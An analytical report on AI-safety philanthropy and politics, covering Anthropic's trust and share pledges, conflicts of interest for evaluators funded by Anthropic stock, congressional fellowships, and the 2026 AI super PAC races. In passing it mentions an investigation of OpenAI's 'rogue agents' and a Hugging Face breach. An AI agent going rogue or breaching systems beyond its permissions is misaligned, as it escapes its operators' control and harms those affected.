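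| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Pay for charitable work | Anthropic owns it, so it can't act as an outside check |
| Donors with small stakes in Anthropic | Sell their shares and give away the proceeds | They can't outvote the co-founders |

People have disputed for years how much the trust could do against stockholders' wishes. In the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust's designers described a stockholder override as a safeguard and said the required majority would grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The 2026 filing made the powers clearer, and Mowshowitz concludes from it that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks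 more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. If he is right, the trust can restrain the founders only while it has employees' support, which OpenAI's board lacked when it failed.

### Which pledges bind?

In October 2026, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to the Public Benefit Fund, a company it wholly owns. Anthropic said in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that its board may add another 2% each time Anthropic's value rises 50% above a set baseline. The fund may give to nonprofits or pay people directly, for example if AI disrupts their work. It will not use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving.

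Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November at $83 a share and was trading at $87.64 on 23 November, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). At that price the fund's 846.8 million shares were worth about $74 billion. Anthropic has already contributed the shares, so this is firmer than a promise, but it has set no timetable for spending the money and can decide who receives it. The further 2% steps are optional.

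The co-founders' pledges to give away 80% of their equity are larger but less binding. The founders together hold about 1.69 billion shares, so the pledges come to roughly $118 billion at the same price. Anthropic calls the pledges voluntary and revocable in its filing, and the founders haven't decided when to give or to whom. They would also give up little control by donating, since a founder can give away 98% of those shares and still help decide how the controlling share votes (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

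About half of Anthropic's employees also take part in a donation programme that matches pledged shares at up to three to one. Canelakes cites TechCrunch estimates that imply these gifts and matches are worth about $70 billion at the November price. Most holders can't sell for up to 180 days after the listing, and the co-founders may have to wait a year. Employees who use donor-advised funds, accounts that hold money already given to charity, have no deadline for passing it on.

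### From share prices to grants

Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving told Smith that AI wealth could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The figure comes from a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Ransohoff estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would have about $370 billion for philanthropy, or $37 billion a year if they gave away 10% of that annually.

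The assets now look large enough. The OpenAI Foundation's stake, the Public Benefit Fund, the founders' pledges and the employee programme total about $390 billion to $480 billion, depending on OpenAI's valuation. The 10% figure is much harder to believe. TNW reports that the OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, which is less than 1% of its stake even at the lower valuation.

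Most of the new money may also go to health, poverty or workers who lose their jobs. But safety philanthropy is so small that even a minor share would greatly increase it. If donors gave away $37 billion a year and spent 5% of it on AI safety, that would equal all the safety giving expected for 2026.

### Can evaluators depend on the shares of a company they examine?

Good Ventures is already an example of this dependence. Kevin Bass (kevinnbass, 2026) says that the foundation holds more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock, up from $500 million early in 2025, and that this stock makes up most of its portfolio. He argues that METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models, can't be independent because the organisations behind it depend on those shares. In his view, the same money also pays for alarming journalism about AI, which creates demand for regulation that would benefit Anthropic.

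The size he gives is plausible. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at about $1 trillion in its last private round, which is close to the roughly fifteenfold increase he describes. But the mid-2026 value is an estimate. Private foundations report their investments in annual tax returns, and Good Ventures' return for 2026 isn't due until 2027.

By Bass's own figures, Good Ventures owns less than 1% of Anthropic, and Anthropic doesn't decide whom the foundation funds, so he goes too far when he calls the evaluator part of "Anthropic's payroll". The evaluator does have a financial incentive not to harm Anthropic, but it is indirect. If a damning report cut Anthropic's share price by 10%, a $7.7 billion holding would lose $770 million. A foundation that gave away 10% of its assets a year would then have $77 million less to give, and a grantee that received 1% of its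 giving would lose $770,000 a year. That would pay several salaries at a small nonprofit, but fear of angering the funder and losing the whole grant would be a stronger reason to stay quiet.

Personal ties make the concern harder to dismiss. Karnofsky, who helped build Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. Some critics within effective altruism also expect donors with Anthropic shares to prefer technical research to campaigns for a pause, even if nobody instructs them to. METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face breach can't settle the question, because it concerned OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic. A better test is whether groups that depend on this money publish findings that hurt Anthropic, and whether they keep their funding afterwards.

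Berger denied that Coefficient is an arm of Anthropic. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he told Smith, adding that Coefficient doesn't have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. Gains on shares held by a charitable foundation can also pay for more grants but can't return to Moskovitz as personal wealth. These points respond better to the charge that Anthropic controls Coefficient than to the charge that Coefficient depends on Anthropic, since the foundation still has more to give when Anthropic does well.

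TNW argues that a fall in AI shares would reduce the budget for examining AI just when more scrutiny is needed. That would be true after a serious accident, but if shares fell because AI progress had stalled, the danger might fall too. Donors might even have reason to hold AI shares deliberately, a strategy investors call mission hedging, because they would then have the most to spend when AI advances fastest and the need is greatest. The strategy works only if the money can buy useful safety work in time, and it would fail if an accident caused the shares to crash.

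Donors can reduce their conflict of interest by selling their shares in AI companies and putting the proceeds into assets unrelated to AI, but they then lose the hedge those shares provide. Evaluators can look for funders with fewer ties to AI companies, such as the Astralis Foundation, but its expected giving for 2026 is only a tenth of what Coefficient expects to give to AI safety.

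## Can safety money compete with industry money in politics?

Donors who want governments to limit AI development face legal restrictions on how they spend. A US charity may pay for research, fellowships and public education, and it may do a limited amount of lobbying, but it may not campaign for or against candidates. Advocacy groups organised under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code may lobby freely, may do some campaigning and don't have to name their donors. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as they don't give to candidates or coordinate with them. Most safety philanthropy is charitable money, so it can pay for an expert to work in a senator's office but can't support the senator's re-election campaign.

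Election money on the safety side comes from individuals, companies and advocacy groups. The biggest network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. The company gave millions to a nonprofit in the network but barred it from spending that money on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). This restriction separates Anthropic's money from election spending less than it seems to, because the money can cover other costs and free other donors' money for elections. Public First's results are therefore partly a test of philanthropy and partly a test of one AI company's political spending against its rivals'.

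### Fellows in Congress

Open Philanthropy advertised a fellowship with fully funded placements of 6 or 12 months in government agencies, congressional offices and think tanks, starting in 2022. It set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, then took over the fellowship, which its founders had started as consultants to Open Philanthropy.

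Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, showed that the three senators handling AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license companies that build advanced AI, also had one. Other fellows worked in the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. At least two fellows attended a closed Senate meeting with chief executives of technology companies.

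This access was cheap because Congress has few staff who understand the technology, and a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay for more. Rival funders were also scarce, so safety donors were the big spenders in a small market. One person quoted in Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* called the money for AI policy fellows and staff "overwhelmingly lopsided" in favour of Open Philanthropy and its allies.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight told Bordelon that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme had no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk and did not steer them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows. But it wrote in a document last updated in August 2022 that the fellowship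 would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks and would welcome a range of views.

The AI researcher Deborah Raji feared that licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had ties to Open Philanthropy. The funder's spokesman answered that rules for frontier models would burden the richest companies and spare start-ups. Who is right depends on how a law defines a frontier model. A threshold based on computing power would cover more small companies each year as chips improve, unless it rose with the computing power used for the largest models.

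Bordelon did not show that a fellow had changed a law. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and the Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act. A year later, companies including IBM, Meta and Nvidia had the advantage in Congress, according to Politico's *In DC a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. Representative Ted Lieu, who had once said he was "freaked out" by advanced AI, now wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent.

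The programme may influence fellows' careers more than legislation. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, reports that every fellow who had finished had stayed in policy or public service. Many probably wanted such jobs already, and other technology fellowships in Congress, such as TechCongress, could have placed some of them.

### The Future of Life Institute

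The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a cleaner test of philanthropy because it refuses money from AI companies, including Anthropic. It began in 2014 and soon used money from Elon Musk to run an academic grant programme in AI safety. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million, more than all the safety giving Manifund counted for 2025. FLI says Buterin has no role in its decisions.

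The institute has since become best known for advocacy. It organised the 2023 pause letter that Tallinn signed, but no lab paused. It had more success pressing the EU to cover general-purpose AI in its AI Act. The final law covers it, although several governments and many other groups wanted this too.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) spent about $17 million in 2024, according to the unaudited estimate in its *Finances*, and $46.2 million in 2025, according to its *Financial Statements*. Spending on media and outreach roughly tripled, from about $1.9 million to $5.8 million, and so did grants to other organisations, from about $8 million to $26.7 million. FLI's accounts don't name the recipients or separate grants to campaign groups from grants to universities.

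### A "doomer industrial complex"?

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then advising President Trump on AI, blamed American distrust of AI on a $1 billion influence campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who maps groups that warn about extinction from AI. In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published a new map with a total of $2.879 billion.

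The charge is strongest when it is about the concentration of funding. A few donors pay for research institutes, fellowships, think tanks and campaigns whose staff cite one another. A legislator may therefore hear the same view from five organisations and take it for a consensus. Weiss-Blatt calls the result top-down. Financial records give this some support, since Coefficient Giving dominates safety giving and a single donor supplied 99% of FLI's revenue in 2025.

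The dollar totals are much weaker evidence. The 2026 map adds together past grants, transfers between organisations and projections of future giving. Transfers can make the same money appear several times. In 2025 a related charity, the Lightcone Foundation, gave FLI $45.2 million, and FLI passed $26.7 million on to other groups. Adding the foundation's gift, FLI's grants and the recipients' budgets would count that $26.7 million three times. If the foundation's money came from Buterin's $665 million gift, as seems likely, including that gift in the total would count the $26.7 million a fourth time.

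That gift has changed these totals before. In a post saved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt explained that her earlier sums of $500 million and $883 million had left out FLI, and that the true figures were closer to $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. Other estimates are much higher. The Bull Moose Project, a group with links to Trump's former chief of staff, claims that the network has spent $5.9 billion and that donors have pledged another $37.8 billion, according to Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. The $5.9 billion is far above any count of safety giving, so it probably includes Coefficient's work on global health and other causes. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026) gives a forecast of well over $100 billion, but that is the value of AI company shares pledged to philanthropy of every kind.

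Sacks's argument also depends on the money having changed public opinion. He pointed out that 83% of people polled in China think AI's benefits outweigh its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of donations. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people mostly worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs. A campaign about extinction seems unlikely to have produced those fears.

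Open Philanthropy replied that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits. This reply addresses the accusation of hostility to technology but not the one about concentration.

### Lobbying

The AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to an essay on the blog The Counterfactual, while the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, the CAIS Action Fund, spent $310,000. The ratio is about 340 to 1, but it compares an industry with one small group. Companies also report their total lobbying spending and the issues they raised, but not how much they spent on each issue, so any estimate for AI probably includes some lobbying on other subjects.

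Weiss-Blatt's total covers many years and includes laboratory research, so comparing it with one year of lobbying would be just as misleading. FLI's media and outreach budget is more comparable to lobbying. At $5.8 million, it is about an eighteenth of the $105 million.

The same essay says that lobbying by the chipmaker Nvidia worked. Nvidia spent $4.97 million on lobbying in 2025, seven times as much as the year before. The Trump administration then weakened limits on chip exports, and Congress dropped a bill that would have tightened them. The timing alone doesn't prove that lobbying caused these decisions, since the administration already favoured the industry.

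Safety groups have done better in the states. The CAIS Action Fund co-sponsored California's SB 1047, the first state bill to regulate the most advanced AI, and got it through the legislature in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it but signed a narrower successor the following year. A group with a tiny budget can have this much influence when a legislator already wants a bill and needs help writing it.

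### The race for New York's 12th District

Leading the Future, a super PAC network, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its main donors included the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports light AI regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First started a few months later to oppose it.

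The two networks opposed each other in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, 39.1% to 35.0%.

Published spending totals for the race vary by several million dollars. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* gave a count just after the vote, while Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026) included spending by safety groups outside Public First.

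| Count | For Bores ($ million) | Against Bores ($ million) | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOTUS | about 13 | about 8 | The two networks |
| Sledge | 21.3 for both sides together | | The two networks |
| Stan | about 15 | more than 8.1 | The two networks |
| Rogelberg | 19 | 8 | All pro-safety super PACs; Leading the Future |

The counts agree about Leading the Future but differ about Bores's supporters. For the supporters, NOTUS and Sledge match, while Stan's figure is roughly $2 million higher with no obvious source for the difference. Stan's figure may count transfers between committees twice, which is an easy mistake when adding up committee totals. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that one Public First committee had sent $740,000 to its Democratic sister committee and $300,000 to its Republican one.

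In the simple contest model, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the spending. With $15 million on his side and $8.1 million on the other, Bores would have had a 65% chance. But a super PAC backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg also spent $10 million to help Lasher, and including that money cuts Bores's chance to 45%. The model is crude, and Lasher was the favourite anyway, with the support of the retiring congressman and the governor.

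Leading the Future beat Bores, the candidate it had targeted, but it didn't get an opponent of regulation, because the winner, Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Lasher said on election night that he would not take his cues from either company, and that he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI. According to *The Influence Machine*, Leading the Future's ads attacked Bores over immigration enforcement, because he had once worked for the data company Palantir. Leading the Future did not ask voters to reject AI rules. The result is therefore weak evidence of what voters thought of Bores's AI law.

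### November 2026

Leading the Future spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Most Republicans in close races lost whether Leading the Future or Public First supported them, so the safety side did not win many of these races either.

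AI accounted for only about a third of the widely quoted $250 million in "crypto and AI" election spending. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) put crypto's total at $170 million, and the remaining $80 million is consistent with the $79 million that Stan reports for AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side. Most of that money went to one race in Ohio, where the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate.

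Within that smaller sum, safety groups and individual donors had outspent Leading the Future by mid-October, $48 million to $28.4 million, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). The comparison is loose, because the $48 million includes personal donations and Leading the Future also used less visible channels. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the group routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleges this broke disclosure rules. Meta was separately spending $65 million on state elections.

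Larger totals combine money from both sides of the fight over AI regulation. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in gifts to industry-affiliated super PACs and advocacy groups, but its list of donors includes Anthropic as well as OpenAI. The total measures how much AI money entered politics, so it can't be used as the budget of regulation's opponents.

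### Why the results are hard to read

A national swing to the Democrats would have defeated many of these candidates regardless of who paid for their ads. *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) reported the morning after the election that Democrats had flipped at least seven Senate seats and were heading for about 258 House seats. Big spenders with no stake in the AI fight also lost. *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’* (Gioino, 2026) lists losses by Elon Musk's pick in Texas and two billionaires who had run for office themselves.

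Voters were also angry about data centres, which they rejected in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline". Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits this anger with helping Democrats in key races. The anger hurt the industry's candidates, but it came more from concerns about noise, land and electricity bills than from anything safety donors have funded. Rogelberg cites a poll from the first half of the year in which AI in general ranked only 29th of 39 issues by importance.

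Win rates are no better a guide. Fairshake, the main crypto super PAC, won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Leading the Future prefers safe seats, which would inflate its win rate in the same way. A fair test would compare each backed candidate with similar ones who received no AI money, in districts that swung by about the same amount, but none of these counts includes that comparison.

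Super PACs may also influence politicians they don't spend money on. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that these campaigns are partly signals to other politicians. *The Influence Machine* cites a LessWrong analysis in which people working on AI policy in Washington said that members of Congress were being advised to avoid pro-safety positions after Leading the Future chose Bores as its main target. This evidence is second-hand and comes from unnamed sources, but a successful threat would not appear in spending records. Sacks now backs an advocacy group that plans to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda, which could have a similar effect.

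By the autumn the threat looked weaker. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter, and Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million after OpenAI staff objected. The network even spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Safety money may have helped reduce the threat, since some donors gave mainly to reassure candidates who might otherwise have kept quiet. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor, told Curi that he stepped in because he didn't want politicians to fear a "very deep-pocketed and ruthless" opponent. But Bores's loss, despite about $15 million in support from Public First, could still worry candidates.
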